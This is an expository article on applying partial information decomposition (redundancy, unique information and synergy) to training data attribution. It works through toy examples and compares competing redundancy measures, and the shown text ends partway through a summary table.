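# Redundant and synergistic contributions of training data to what a model learns

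## Background: training examples, mutual information and its three parts

Machine-learning models acquire their behaviour from training examples such as documents, images or worked problems. Researchers who study training data attribution try to establish which examples produced which behaviour, where a behaviour is anything measurable that a trained model does, such as answering a question correctly. This is harder because the contributions of individual examples often do not add up. Two examples may teach a model the same thing, so that either can be removed without loss, or they may teach it something only in combination. Williams and Beer (2010), in *Nonnegative Decomposition of Multivariate Information*, proposed partial information decomposition (PID) to distinguish these cases and quantify each. PID divides the information that several variables carry about another variable into distinct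 parts. Liardi, Down and colleagues (2026), in *The mathematical landscape of partial information decomposition*, list applications to neural networks, gene regulation and labour markets. No published study appears to compute a full decomposition over the training examples of a language model, so for now PID's implications for training data rest more on definitions than on measurement.

Suppose a language model has to say which bank of the river the village mill stands on. Two documents in its training set contain the sentence "The mill stands on the north bank", and nothing else in the set mentions the mill. If we delete either document and retrain the model, it can still answer, but if we delete both, it can only guess.

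Now suppose that one document contains "The mill stands on the same bank as the church" and the other "The church stands on the north bank". A model that learns both sentences and combines them will answer correctly. A model that learns only one has no information about which bank the mill is on. Liardi and colleagues draw the same contrast with letters. Two copies of a plain message carry it redundantly, while an encrypted letter and a second letter explaining how to decrypt it carry the message only together.

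Real models are worse at combining two premises than this sketch suggests. *ImplicitHop* (2026) tested whether the language models DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron could chain facts from memory with step-by-step reasoning switched off. They succeeded 37 to 64 per cent of the time with two facts and at most 12 per cent with four or more, although they knew every fact separately. When the prompt supplied the facts, under invented names, the same models chained up to three of them with at least 94 per cent accuracy. A model may therefore store both premises and never reach the conclusion. In that case, deleting a premise from the training data doesn't affect whether the model reaches the conclusion, even if the data contain no duplicate of that premise.

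### Retraining as the reference

To find out what some examples did, the most direct method is to train again without them and compare the two models. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, set this out as a function. Training, A, takes a list w of weights, one per example, and returns the parameters of a model, A(w). An example with weight 1 takes part as usual, and weight 0 removes it. Everything else that shapes the result, such as the model's architecture and the optimiser, belongs to A itself. For a test question q, a measurement φ turns the parameters into a number, for instance the model's loss, which falls as its answers improve. The observed value is then

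f(w) = φ(A(w)),

and the effect of removing a group of examples is f with those weights at 0, minus f with every weight at 1. For a single example this difference is the leave-one-out effect; for a set of examples it is the group effect.

A variable that is 1 when an example is in the training set and 0 when it is not is a keep indicator. With keep indicators z1 and z2, the two cases of the mill become two short formulas, which Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, give in a more general form. Let v be 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if it does not:

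- duplicate documents: v = z1 + z2 − z1z2
- two premises: v = z1z2

Neither formula is a sum of fixed contributions from each document. Each duplicate has a leave-one-out effect of zero, but removing both loses the whole answer. Removing either premise alone loses the whole answer, so adding the two premises' leave-one-out effects would count the same loss twice.

Heidari and colleagues built a reasoning task that contains both patterns. The model has to apply three arithmetic relations in sequence, and some groups of training data supply the same relation. The researchers trained a separate model from scratch on each subset of groups they observed. Twenty-four groups allow about 16.8 million subsets, and they used 512 or 1,024 of these to fit their predictors. Their work is the closest to a decomposition of training data, but it measures interactions, meaning departures from additivity in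 the model's performance, not amounts of information.

Retraining is a clear standard, but it leaves open how to handle randomness. Two runs on the same data can produce different models because training involves random steps, such as ordering the examples. Chen and colleagues fix every source of randomness, so the same weights always give the same parameters. Ilyas and colleagues, in *Datamodels* (2022), allow the output to be a random function of the training subset. *GUDA* (2026) compares image generators trained with and without a whole group, such as an artistic style. It uses "counterfactual" only for this comparison, not for a claim within a formal causal model.

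Retraining takes a lot of compute, so many researchers use estimates that need less, such as influence functions, and then check them by retraining. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution methods on language models, uses training data with planted falsehoods, one of which replaces Italy with Canada. The test removes the ten examples that a method ranks highest for each entity, retrains the model and counts how often the falsehood still appears. Duplicates weaken this check, because the model could still repeat a falsehood that has more than ten copies even if the ten removed examples were all genuine sources of it.

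### Entropy and mutual information

Retraining measures the size of a change. Information theory measures how far knowledge of one variable reduces uncertainty about another. The uncertainty of a variable T is its entropy,

H(T) = Σ p(t) log2(1/p(t)),

where p(t) is the probability of the value t and the sum runs over all possible values. The unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, four equally likely outcomes have 2 bits, and a coin that lands heads three times in four has about 0.81. If T is certain, its entropy is zero.

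H(T|X) stands for the uncertainty about T that remains, on average, once X is known. Mutual information is the reduction:

I(X;T) = H(T) − H(T|X).

Conditional mutual information is the reduction that X1 brings to someone who already knows X2:

I(X1;T|X2) = H(T|X2) − H(T|X1,X2).

These quantities are defined for random variables, but the text of a finished document is fixed, so applying them requires specifying how the text could have been different. In the mill example, suppose an author tosses a fair coin to choose between the north and south banks, writes the documents to match, and trains a model on them. The sources X1 and X2 are the contents of the two documents, and the target T is the model's answer, which is correct whenever the documents determine which bank was chosen.

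If X1 and X2 are duplicate documents, each removes the full 1 bit of uncertainty about T, so I(X1;T) and I(X2;T) are both 1 bit. The pair together also provides only 1 bit. X1 adds nothing once X2 is known, so I(X1;T|X2) = 0. *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (Wibral, Lizier and Priesemann, 2014) describes a similar case with three neurons. Each neuron's response carries 1 bit about a stimulus, but all three together carry 2 bits instead of 3 because two of the neurons always respond alike.

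The author tosses two coins for the two premises, one to choose the church's bank and one to choose whether the mill is on the same bank or the opposite one. The mill's position is the exclusive-or (XOR) of the two tosses, a function that equals 1 when exactly one of its two input bits is 1. Someone who knows only one of the premises still has even odds on whether the mill is on the north or south bank. Hence I(X1;T) = I(X2;T) = 0, while the pair provides 1 bit. Conditioning on X2 now raises, rather than lowers, the information X1 provides about T, from 0 to 1 bit.

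### Four unknowns and three equations

Mutual information on its own does not separate overlap from combination when both occur at once. Williams and Beer therefore divide the information that two sources carry about a target into redundant information R, which each source provides on its own; unique information U1 and U2, which one source provides and the other does not; and synergistic information S, which is available only from the two together. The parts satisfy

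I(X1;T) = R + U1

I(X2;T) = R + U2

I(X1,X2;T) = R + U1 + U2 + S.

If no part is negative, these equations determine every part in the simplest cases. For the duplicates, R + U1 and the total are both 1 bit, so U2 and S are zero. Since R + U2 is also 1 bit, R = 1 and U1 = 0. For XOR, the first two equations imply that R, U1 and U2 are zero, so the whole bit is synergistic.

Unlike XOR, most pairs of premises are not purely synergistic. Suppose mills stand on the same bank as the church three times in four. The church's position then carries 1 − 0.811 = 0.189 bits about the mill's. The sentence that relates the two buildings still carries no information about the mill on its own, so R and U1 are zero, U2 is 0.189 and S is 0.811.

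In general, however, the equations do not determine the parts. As Venkatesh, Bennett and colleagues (2023) point out in *Gaussian Partial Information Decomposition*, there are four undefined quantities and only three equations. Griffith and Ho (2014), in *Quantifying Redundant Information in Predicting a Target Random Variable*, give two examples that show the problem. In the first, the target consists of two independent bits, and each source carries one of them. In the second, the target consists of a bit that both sources contain and another that is the XOR of their remaining bits. The first is meant to have only unique information and the second only redundant and synergistic information, yet all three mutual informations are the same in both.

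| Example | I(X1;T) | I(X2;T) | I(X1,X2;T) | R | U1 | U2 | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| XOR | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Mill usually near church | 0 | 0.189 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.189 | 0.811 |
| Separate bits | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Shared bit plus XOR | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The three mutual informations are not enough to tell the last two rows apart. Researchers have to define one of the four parts separately, most often R, and can then calculate the other three from the equations. Liardi and colleagues count at least 19 approaches to this and find no consensus among them.

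### Redundancy minus synergy

One combination of the parts does not depend on that choice. The sum of I(X1;T) and I(X2;T) contains R twice, and subtracting the joint information removes one R, both unique parts and an S:

R − S = I(X1;T) + I(X2;T) − I(X1,X2;T).

This difference is the co-information. It is 1 bit for the duplicates and −1 bit for XOR. Williams and Beer use the opposite sign and call it interaction information, so a positive value in their paper means that synergy outweighs redundancy.

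Co-information gives only the difference between redundancy and synergy. It is zero for the separate bits, which have neither, and also for the shared bit plus XOR, which has one bit of each. A value near zero is therefore not evidence that two sources act independently. With three sources, even the sign does not distinguish redundancy from synergy. Williams and Beer show that interaction information is +1 bit both when the three sources are copies of the target and when the target is the XOR of all three.

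The number of parts also grows very fast with the number of sources. Williams and Beer count more than 5 × 10²² parts for eight sources and a target, and nobody can enumerate the parts for a training set with millions of documents. The two-source equations remain usable because a source can be a collection of variables. For example, X1 can be one document and X2 the rest of the training set.

### An example alone and an example removed

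There are two natural ways to value a source, and both have exact expressions in these terms. What X1 provides on its own is I(X1;T), which equals U1 + R. What disappears when X1 goes and X2 stays is the joint information minus what X2 still provides:

I(X1;T|X2) = I(X1,X2;T) − I(X2;T) = (R + U1 + U2 + S) − (R + U2) = U1 + S.

The value of an example on its own thus includes information that other examples duplicate, but not what it contributes only in combination with them. The reverse is true of its value when it is removed from the full set or, equivalently, added last. Neither value isolates the example's unique information. Measuring them resembles training on only that example and retraining on everything else, but the values are in bits and measure how well the sources predict the target, not a change in accuracy.

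Which test is better depends on the purpose. In *A Rigorous Information-Theoretic Definition of Redundancy and Relevancy in Feature Selection*, Wollstadt, Schmitt and Wibral (2021) want small sets of input variables that predict an outcome well. U1 + S is the right score for this because a variable that repeats the ones already chosen scores zero. *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance* (2022) describes the opposite aim, in which methods that explain data should credit a variable with all the redundant information it carries. For training examples, the removal score gives both copies of the mill sentence zero, which is useful for pruning a dataset but misleading for finding where the model learned the fact.

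The two scores can agree and still both differ from the amount of unique information. In an example from Venkatesh and colleagues, the target consists of three independent bits, A, B and C. One source contains A, B and an encrypted copy of C, and the other contains B and the key. The first source provides 2 bits alone (A and B), and removing it loses 2 bits (A and C), although only A is unique to it. The second source provides 1 bit alone (B), and removing it loses 1 bit (C), although it has no unique information.

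As long as no part is negative, U1 cannot exceed the smaller of the two test scores, so a zero on either test rules out unique information. Subtracting I(X2;T) from I(X1;T) gives exactly U1 − U2 under any definition of redundancy. In the example with the key, this difference is 1 bit, so the source with the encrypted copy has between 1 and 2 bits of unique information, and the source with the key has between 0 and 1.

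## What is treated as random, and why it changes the answer

In the mill example, an author tossed coins before writing the documents. A real training set has no such specified source of randomness, so its entropy is zero until someone decides what could have been different. That decision can change net redundancy into net synergy even if the documents stay the same.

The theory of PID does not determine what to treat as random. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, recommend PID as a test of whether an AI system is more than the sum of its parts, but they note that researchers must choose the parts, the target, the timescale and the redundancy measure. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, faced the same problem in measuring how much a model stores about its data. They had one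 dataset and one trained model, and a single sample is not enough to estimate an entropy. For ordinary text they therefore used Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest description that reproduces a string. It is uncomputable, so they approximated it from the probabilities that models assign to the text. They also trained models on random strings, whose entropy they knew because they had chosen the distribution, and estimated that GPT-style models store about 3.6 bits per parameter.

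The training run may not be random either, because programmers usually fix the random seed. Harutyunyan, Achille and colleagues (2021) point out in *Estimating Informativeness of Samples with Smooth Unique Information* that some measures of what an example contributes become infinite when training is deterministic. They avoid this by adding noise to the weights.

Many applications of PID in machine learning treat something else as random. *Quantifying Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition* (Halder, Hamman and colleagues, 2024) considers an image drawn at random from a dataset of birds, with the image's foreground and background as the sources and its label as the target. Most waterbirds in the dataset appear against water, and the background's unique information about the label exceeded the foreground's total information about it. This explains why a model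 might rely on the background, but identifying which photographs led the model to do so requires using training examples as the sources.

### Dependence before and after the target is known

Co-information, R − S, makes the effect of the choice visible. What X1 provides alone is U1 + R, and what disappears when X1 goes is U1 + S, so

R − S = I(X1;T) − I(X1;T|X2).

The chain rule of information states that what two variables provide together equals what one provides plus what the other then adds. Applied to the information that X2 and T provide about X1, in either order, it gives

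I(X1;T) + I(X1;X2|T) = I(X1;X2) + I(X1;T|X2).

Rearranging the second equation and substituting it into the first gives

R − S = I(X1;X2) − I(X1;X2|T).

The first term measures how strongly the sources depend on each other, and the second measures the same dependence once the target is known. There is net redundancy if knowing the target reduces the dependence, and net synergy if knowing it increases the dependence.

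Neuroscientists draw a related distinction when they compare how different neurons respond to a stimulus. *Distributed representations of prediction error signals across the cortical hierarchy are synergistic* lists three kinds of independence. In the notation used here, activity independence means that I(X1;X2) is zero, conditional independence means that I(X1;X2|T) is zero, and information independence requires only that these two quantities are equal.

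For training data, three choices of what varies each set one of the terms to zero, which fixes the sign of R − S:

| What varies | Target | Assumption | Result | Practical question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unknown fact, and the errors in documents about it | The fact | Documents are independent once the fact is known | R ≥ S | How much does another document add to what the others establish? |
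| The content of the examples | The trained weights | Examples are independent | R ≤ S | How much about the examples can someone recover from the model? |
| Which documents from a fixed collection enter training | A behaviour | Keep indicators are independent | R ≤ S | How well does the list of included documents predict the behaviour? |

These signs follow mathematically from the assumptions, whatever the model. The numbers for mills, bits and coin tosses in the examples below are also calculated, not measured on trained models.

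### Documents that report an unknown fact

Suppose a fair coin decides which bank the mill stands on. Two travellers each name the right bank nine times in ten, and their errors are independent. A single report leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty, the entropy of a coin that lands heads nine times in ten, so it provides 0.531 bits of information.

The two reports agree 82 per cent of the time. They are then right in 81 cases out of 82, which leaves 0.095 bits of uncertainty. When they disagree, they cancel out and the full bit remains. The average uncertainty is

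0.82 × 0.095 + 0.18 × 1 = 0.258 bits,

so the pair provides 0.742 bits, and

R − S = 0.531 + 0.531 − 0.742 = 0.320 bits.

This is also I(X1;X2), the information that one report provides about the other, because the reports are related only through where the mill is and their errors are independent. R cannot exceed what one report provides about where the mill is, so if no part is negative, R lies between 0.32 and 0.53 bits. S then lies between 0 and 0.21 bits, so there can be some synergy even when the net effect is redundancy.

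If the second traveller copies the first, mistakes included, the reports are no longer independent given the fact. Together they provide only the 0.531 bits that one report provides, so R − S rises to 0.531. Reports that are independent given the fact are less redundant than copies, but their redundancy still exceeds their synergy.

Each further independent report adds less information. The first provides 0.53 bits, the second 0.21 and the third 0.12. Krause and Guestrin (2012), in *Near-optimal Nonmyopic Value of Information in Graphical Models*, prove that returns diminish in this way for any number of observations that are independent given the target. They wanted to place a limited number of temperature sensors in a building. Because returns diminish, repeatedly adding the most informative remaining sensor obtains at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the information that the best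 set of the same size provides. The same reasoning applies to choosing which documents about a fact to collect or keep, if the independence assumption holds.

However, the guarantee applies to information measured in bits, not to its value for a decision. *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (2014) shows that the value of observations for a decision need not diminish, even when they are independent given the target, because it may take several to change the decision. Suppose a carter will take grain to the north bank only if at least 95 per cent sure that the mill is there. One report makes the carter 90 per cent sure, which is not enough, but two matching reports raise this to 98.8 per cent, and the carter goes. Similarly, a model that answers only above some level of confidence might answer only if it is trained on both documents, even though they are redundant on balance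 about the fact itself.

### Independent examples and the trained weights

Researchers who study memorisation usually ask a different question. They treat the content of the examples as random and the trained weights, W, as the target. If the examples are independent, I(X1;X2) is zero and

R − S = −I(X1;X2|W),

which is never positive.

Suppose two examples are random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, and training only counts the ones, so W is 0, 1 or 2. A W of 0 or 2 reveals both examples, but a W of 1 doesn't show which example is 1. Each example shares half a bit of information with W, but the pair shares 1.5 bits, so R − S is −0.5. The examples were independent before training, but once we know that W is 1, we can work out either example from the other. *An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) calls this kind of link an artificial dependence. If training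 instead stored each bit in a separate weight, the link would not arise and R − S would be zero.

The gap between single examples and the whole set can be much larger. Bu, Zou and Veeravalli (2019), in *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error*, consider a learner that outputs the average of n numbers from a normal distribution. Each number alone provides ½ log2(n/(n−1)) bits about the average, which is half a bit when n is 2. All n numbers together provide infinitely many bits, because they determine the average exactly and specifying a real number exactly takes infinitely many bits. They prove that, for independent examples, the information from each example alone never adds up to more than the information from all of them together. They use the smaller sum to tighten a limit on generalisation error, the expected difference between a model's loss on new data and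 its loss on the training data.

*Tighter expected generalization error bounds via Wasserstein distance* (2021) adds an upper limit. For a training set of independent examples Z1 to Zn,

Σ I(W;Zi) ≤ I(W;Z1,…,Zn) ≤ Σ I(W;Zi|all other examples).

The left-hand sum adds up what each example contributes alone, and the right-hand sum adds up what is lost when each example is removed. With two examples, both inequalities reduce to R ≤ S once the parts are written out. In the counting example, the left-hand sum is 1 bit, the middle quantity is 1.5 bits, and the right-hand sum is 2 bits.

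In the extreme case, a model's weights depend on the training set as a whole but are independent of every individual example, as in XOR. *Formal limitations of sample-wise information-theoretic generalization bounds* (2022) constructs a learner like this. At least half the time, its loss on new data differs from its training loss by 0.25 or more. Checking the examples one at a time would not reveal this gap. According to *On information captured by neural networks* (2023), measuring the information in pairs of examples is enough to give guarantees for a single training run, which measurements of single examples cannot provide without further assumptions.

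This also matters for measurements of memorisation. Morris and colleagues estimate a model's capacity by adding up what it stores about each example. They prove that, for independent examples, this sum cannot exceed what the model stores about the whole dataset, so the sum can miss information that the weights hold only about combinations of examples.

Net synergy depends on what the analyst treats as random, not only on the training procedure. Suppose the counting model receives the travellers' two reports, coded as 1 for north and 0 for south. An analyst who knows where the mill stands treats only the errors as random. The errors are independent, and R − S is −0.18 bits. For a second analyst, who does not know where the mill stands, the reports share 0.32 bits with each other and 0.18 bits given W, so R − S is 0.32 − 0.18 = +0.14 bits. The reports, the model and the target are the same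 for both analysts, but only the second treats the mill's position as random.

The same example separates what the model has learned about the world from what it has stored about its data. For the second analyst, the weights contain 1.50 bits about the reports, of which 0.74 concern the position of the mill and 0.76 concern only which mistakes the travellers made. Morris and colleagues divide memorisation in the same way, calling the first part generalisation and the second unintended memorisation. They define generalisation as the information between data and weights, minus the information that remains between them once the process that generates the data is known. This difference has the form of a co-information. Since training has access to the process only through the data, it equals the information that the weights carry about the process. Someone worried about private details in a training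 set would look at the 0.76 bits, and someone who wants to know whether the model has learned where the mill is would look at the 0.74.

### Fixed documents, kept or left out

To study deletion, there is no need to imagine different text. A researcher can leave the documents as they are, toss a fair coin for each to decide whether it enters the training set, and train a model on the result. The sources are the keep indicators z1 and z2, and the target is a behaviour v. Separate coins are independent, so

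R − S = −I(z1;z2|v),

and net redundancy is again impossible. This holds for any documents, any training method and any behaviour. Even the duplicate documents about the mill come out at −0.19 bits, the same as the two premises.

This result is consistent with Riedl and Rosas's claim that cloned parts can provide only redundant information. The duplicates did have one full bit of redundancy when their content was the source. But two documents with identical text can have independent keep indicators, so that learning that one copy is in the training set reveals nothing about whether the other is. Net synergy between keep indicators is therefore not evidence that the documents complement each other in content.

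Steinke and Zakynthinou (2020), in *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information*, introduced a closely related design to study generalisation. They imagine tossing a coin for each pair of known data points to choose which one enters the training set, then measure how much the trained model reveals about the tosses. This measures how well someone could recognise the training data among known candidates, while the mutual information between data and weights measures how well someone could reconstruct the data without being given candidates. Each toss contributes at most one bit, so a model that reveals k of its training points and nothing about the rest scores k bits, even if each point is a real number that would take infinitely many bits to write down.

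The sign result depends on choosing at random, independently for each document, whether to keep it. Some designs instead fix the size of the training set. In the leave-m-out design from *On Unified and Sharpened CMI Bounds for Generalization Errors* (Lu, Frey and colleagues, 2026), the training set consists of n examples chosen at random from n + m. The keep indicators are therefore not independent, because keeping one example leaves fewer places for the others.

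Suppose one of three documents is left out at random, and the behaviour depends only on whether the first is present. The second document has no effect on the behaviour, but its keep indicator still provides 0.25 bits about the behaviour, because if the second document is missing, the first must be present. R − S is therefore +0.25 bits, entirely because of the sampling design. With n documents or groups, the correlation between two keep indicators is −1/(n − 1), so the effect is negligible for thousands of documents but not for a handful of large groups.

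As the number of left-out examples grows without limit, Lu and colleagues' bounds approach the older kind, in which the content of the examples is unknown. With an endless pool of alternatives, finding out which examples a developer used amounts to finding out what they contain.

### When the target is only one aspect of the world

Documents are net redundant about a fact only if they are independent once that fact is known. Independent errors don't guarantee that independence if the documents also depend on something other than the fact.

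Suppose that one document gives the height of the mill's roof above the river, and another gives the height of the ground on which the mill stands. Let f be the height of the building and g the height of the ground, each measured as a deviation from its average and scaled to a standard normal distribution. The documents report

y1 = f + g + error

y2 = g + error,

where the errors are independent and normal with variance 0.1. The target is f, the height of the building.

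For normal variables, information is half the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the variance of an observation and the variance that remains once the target is known. The variance of y1 is 2.1, of which 1.1 remains when f is known, so

I(y1;f) = ½ log2(2.1/1.1) = 0.47 bits.

The height of the ground is unrelated to that of the building, so I(y2;f) = 0. But y2 helps to interpret y1. Knowing y2 reduces the variance of g from 1 to 0.091, which leaves y1 with a variance of 1.191. Of this, only 0.191 does not come from f, so

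I(y1,y2;f) = ½ log2(1.191/0.191) = 1.32 bits.

The equations of the decomposition now have only one solution without negative parts, so all measures that keep the parts non-negative must give it. Since y2 alone provides no information, R and U2 are both zero, U1 is 0.47 bits, and the remaining 0.85 bits are synergy. Venkatesh and colleagues study a more general form of this arrangement, in which one source is a signal plus noise and the other contains only correlated noise, and the three measures they compare give identical results. They also show that the synergy can grow without limit. In the mill example, reducing the variance of the errors to 0.01 raises the joint information to 2.84 bits, while the information from y1 alone stays just below half a bit.

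The same documents are redundant on balance if the target is both heights, f and g, together. Document y1 provides 2.20 bits about the pair, y2 provides 1.73 and the two together provide 3.52, so R − S is +0.41. Only independent errors remain in the documents once both heights are known, but if only f is known, both documents still vary with the ground and share more information than they did before f was known.

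The two premises about the mill and the church are a noiseless example of this pattern. If the target is the outcome of both coin tosses, each premise provides 1 bit and the pair provides 2, so R − S is zero. If the target is only the mill's position, R − S is −1. Krause and Guestrin similarly use XOR to show that diminishing returns can fail when observations are not independent given the target.

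The document about the ground provides no information about the building's height on its own, so a search for documents that are informative about the height would miss it. Deleting it would still remove 0.85 of the 1.32 bits.

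## The competing measures of redundancy

The information in the two documents about the mill's height has only one decomposition without negative parts, because one of the documents provides no information about the height on its own. When each source provides some information on its own, the equations usually allow a range of values for R without making any part negative. Each definition of redundancy gives its own value for R, which sometimes falls outside that range.

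Three small cases show most of the differences. In the first, two documents both state which bank the mill stands on, and the target is that bank. In the second, one document gives the mill's bank and the other gives the church's. Separate coin tosses decide the two banks, and the target is both banks. In the third, a model answers a question only if two premises are both in its training set. The sources are the premises' keep indicators, two separate fair coin tosses that decide whether each premise goes in. The target is their AND, which equals 1 only when both tosses are 1.

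If no part is negative, R must be 1 bit for the copies, but it can be anything from 0 to 1 bit for the unrelated facts. For the premises, each toss provides 0.311 bits about whether the model answers, and the pair provides 0.811. R therefore lies between 0 and 0.311 bits, and S is 0.189 bits larger than R. Griffith and Ho remark that researchers had agreed only on this range for AND.

### Comparing amounts of information

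Williams and Beer compare the sources separately for each value of the target. The information that a source X provides about one particular value t is its specific information,

I(X;t) = Σ p(x|t) log2(p(t|x)/p(t)),

where the sum runs over the values of X. Redundancy is the smaller of the two sources' specific informations, averaged over the target:

R = Σ p(t) min[I(X1;t), I(X2;t)].

Timme, Alford and colleagues (2012) explain in *Multivariate information measures* that the minimum is meant to capture what both sources contribute about a given state of the target. They consider it an advantage that the resulting parts are never negative.

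This measure can find redundancy between unrelated facts, as it does in the example. There are four equally likely answers, and either document raises the probability of the right one from 1/4 to 1/2. Each document therefore provides 1 bit of specific information about every answer, so R is 1 bit. That leaves no unique information and 1 bit of synergy, although the documents are about different buildings. Harder, Salge and Polani objected in 2013 that the measure counts information as shared when the sources only provide the same amount of it. A developer who used the measure to remove redundant documents could delete the only source of a fact.

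Barrett's minimum rule is simpler still. It sets R to the smaller of I(X1;T) and I(X2;T), so at least one source never has any unique information. Barrett designed it for variables with a joint normal (Gaussian) distribution. Suppose two surveyors measure the height of the mill, a standard normal variable, with independent normal errors of variance 0.1 and 1. Their reports provide 1.73 and 0.50 bits about the height, and together they provide 1.79. The rule gives R = 0.50, U1 = 1.23, U2 = 0 and S = 0.06. This is reasonable, since the second report is only a noisier version of the first. Deleting the second report loses the 0.06 bits gained by combining the two.

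According to Liardi and colleagues, several other measures, including Williams and Beer's, agree with the minimum rule for two Gaussian sources and a single target variable. Outside that setting, the minimum rule has the same fault as Williams and Beer's measure. Riedl and Rosas use the minimum rule in their proposed test for emergence in AI. The rule would assign a bit of synergy to two agents that each know a different, unrelated fact.

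### Fixing each source's relation to the target

Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues (2013), in *Quantifying unique information*, start from the idea that if one source has unique information, someone should be able to make some decision better with that source than with the other. Someone who sees only one source can't use the relation between the two, so Bertschinger and colleagues assume that the redundancy R and the unique information U1 and U2 depend only on how each source relates to the target.

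The measure therefore considers every joint distribution Q that keeps p(x1,t) and p(x2,t) as they are but may change how the sources relate to each other. It defines

U1 = min I_Q(X1;T|X2),

where the minimum runs over all such Q. The quantity on the right is U1 + S, and by assumption only S can vary with Q. U1 therefore cannot exceed the smallest value of the sum, and the measure sets it equal to that value. It follows that R is the smallest redundancy that any non-negative measure with the same assumption can give.

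For the unrelated facts, the target determines both documents, so only one Q is possible. Each document has 1 bit of unique information, and R and S are zero. For the premises, Q can make the two tosses always match. Neither toss then adds information to the other, so U1 and U2 are zero and R is 0.311 bits. But in a quarter of the training sets under this Q, both premises are present and the model still fails, which never happens in the actual case. Critics say the method inflates the correlation between the sources.

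*Interpreting Reasoning of Large Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition* (Halder, Zhang and Dutta, 2026) applies this measure to steps of written reasoning, with the final answer as the target. A step counts as repetitive if its redundancy with the earlier steps outweighs both its unique information and its synergy. On reasoning with labelled redundant steps, the paper's index was over 10 percentage points more accurate than comparisons based on text similarity or information gain. The paper also uses the index to choose reasoning traces for fine-tuning, and models trained on less repetitive traces reasoned more efficiently. The sources in this study are steps within a trace rather than training examples.

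Kolchinsky, in *A Novel Approach to the Partial Information Decomposition* (2019), uses a related idea that works for any number of sources. A variable Q is a garbling of a source if someone could reproduce Q's relation to the target by adding noise to that source. Redundancy is the most information that any garbling of all the sources provides:

R = max I(Q;T), where Q is a garbling of every source.

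One of two sources has no unique information exactly when it is no better than the other for any decision about the target, a comparison statisticians call the Blackwell order. The premises have identical relations to the target, and each is therefore a garbling of the other, so neither has unique information and R is again 0.311 bits.

Kolchinsky's measure can produce negative parts. Suppose the mill and the church never both stand on the south bank, and the other three combinations are equally likely. Gomes and Figueiredo (2024) work through a case of this form in *A Measure of Synergy Based on Union Information*. Each document provides 0.918 bits about the two banks, and the pair provides 1.585. The measure finds no redundancy, so the synergy S must be −0.251 bits for the parts to sum to 1.585. Gomes and Figueiredo call this negative synergy "arguably meaningless". They think ruling out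 one of the four combinations should not change the kinds of information present.

Lyu, Clark and Raviv (2025), in *Multivariate Partial Information Decomposition*, also keep each source's relation to the target, but do not search for a minimum. They calculate U1 as the value I(X1;T|X2) would have if the sources were independent given the target. The resulting formula is explicit but fails on duplicates that contain errors. If the second traveller in the earlier example copies the first, mistakes included, the formula replaces one copy with an independent report of the same accuracy, which would add 0.21 bits. Each copy therefore receives 0.21 bits of unique information, although deleting either one loses nothing, and S is −0.21 bits.

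### Looking for a variable in both sources

Griffith and colleagues take the most literal approach. Redundancy is the most information about the target in any variable that someone could compute exactly from either source:

R = max I(Q;T), where Q is a function of X1 and also a function of X2.

Two unrelated facts have no such variable in common, and neither do two separate coin tosses, so R is zero for both the unrelated facts and the premises.

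The measure is unsuitable for near-duplicates because it requires Q to be an exact function of each source. Griffith and Ho consider two sources that differ once in a thousand cases. The first always matches the target, and the second provides 0.99 bits about it, all of which the first also provides. The measure gives zero redundancy, because no informative variable can be computed from both sources without error. If the sources never differed, it would give a full bit. Griffith and Ho therefore propose a looser version in which Q need not be a function of each source, but must provide no information about the target beyond what each source already provides. This version gives the expected 0.99 bits, but it leads to negative synergy in other cases.

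### Measuring one outcome at a time

Pointwise measures start from individual outcomes, and individual outcomes can mislead. The pointwise information

i(x;t) = log2(p(t|x)/p(t))

is negative when x lowers the probability of the value that the target actually has. Suppose the first premise is in the training set and the second is not, so the model fails. Someone who learns only that the first premise is in lowers the probability of failure from 3/4 to 1/2, which is −0.585 bits.

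Ince (2017) counts overlap only for outcomes where the sources change the target's probability in the same direction. This gives 1 bit for the copies and 0 bits for the unrelated facts.

Finn and Lizier (2018), in *Pointwise Partial Information Decomposition using the Specificity and Ambiguity Lattices*, write pointwise information as a difference, log2(1/p(x)) − log2(1/p(x|t)). They call the first term specificity and the second ambiguity. Redundancy is the smaller specificity minus the smaller ambiguity, averaged over all outcomes:

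R = Σ p(x1,x2,t) [min log2(1/p(xi)) − min log2(1/p(xi|t))].

The two minima may come from different sources, so R can exceed the information that either source provides. For the premises, R is 0.561 bits, so each source's unique information is −0.25 bits.

Makkeh and colleagues (2021) ask what two observers both know if each sees one source. If X1 = x1 and X2 = x2, both observers can be sure that at least one of these statements is true. Redundancy is the average information in that shared knowledge:

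R = Σ p(x1,x2,t) log2(p(t | X1=x1 or X2=x2)/p(t)).

Suppose that the mill and the church are both on the north bank. A reader of either document knows that at least one of the two buildings is on the north bank, which excludes only the case in which both are on the south bank. The probability of the right answer rises from 1/4 to 1/3, so the unrelated facts have 0.415 bits of redundancy. *Novel Inconsistency Results for Partial Information Decomposition* (Matthias, Makkeh and colleagues, 2025) defends this result on the grounds that the readers share some knowledge even though their documents are about different things.

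### The same cases under each measure

The table gives R, U1, U2 and S in that order, in bits, calculated from the formulas above.

| Measure | Two copies | Two unrelated facts | Two premises (AND) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum specific information | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.31, 0, 0, 0.50 |
| Minimum rule | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0.31, 0, 0, 0.50 |
| Optimised unique information | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0.31, 0, 0, 0.50 |
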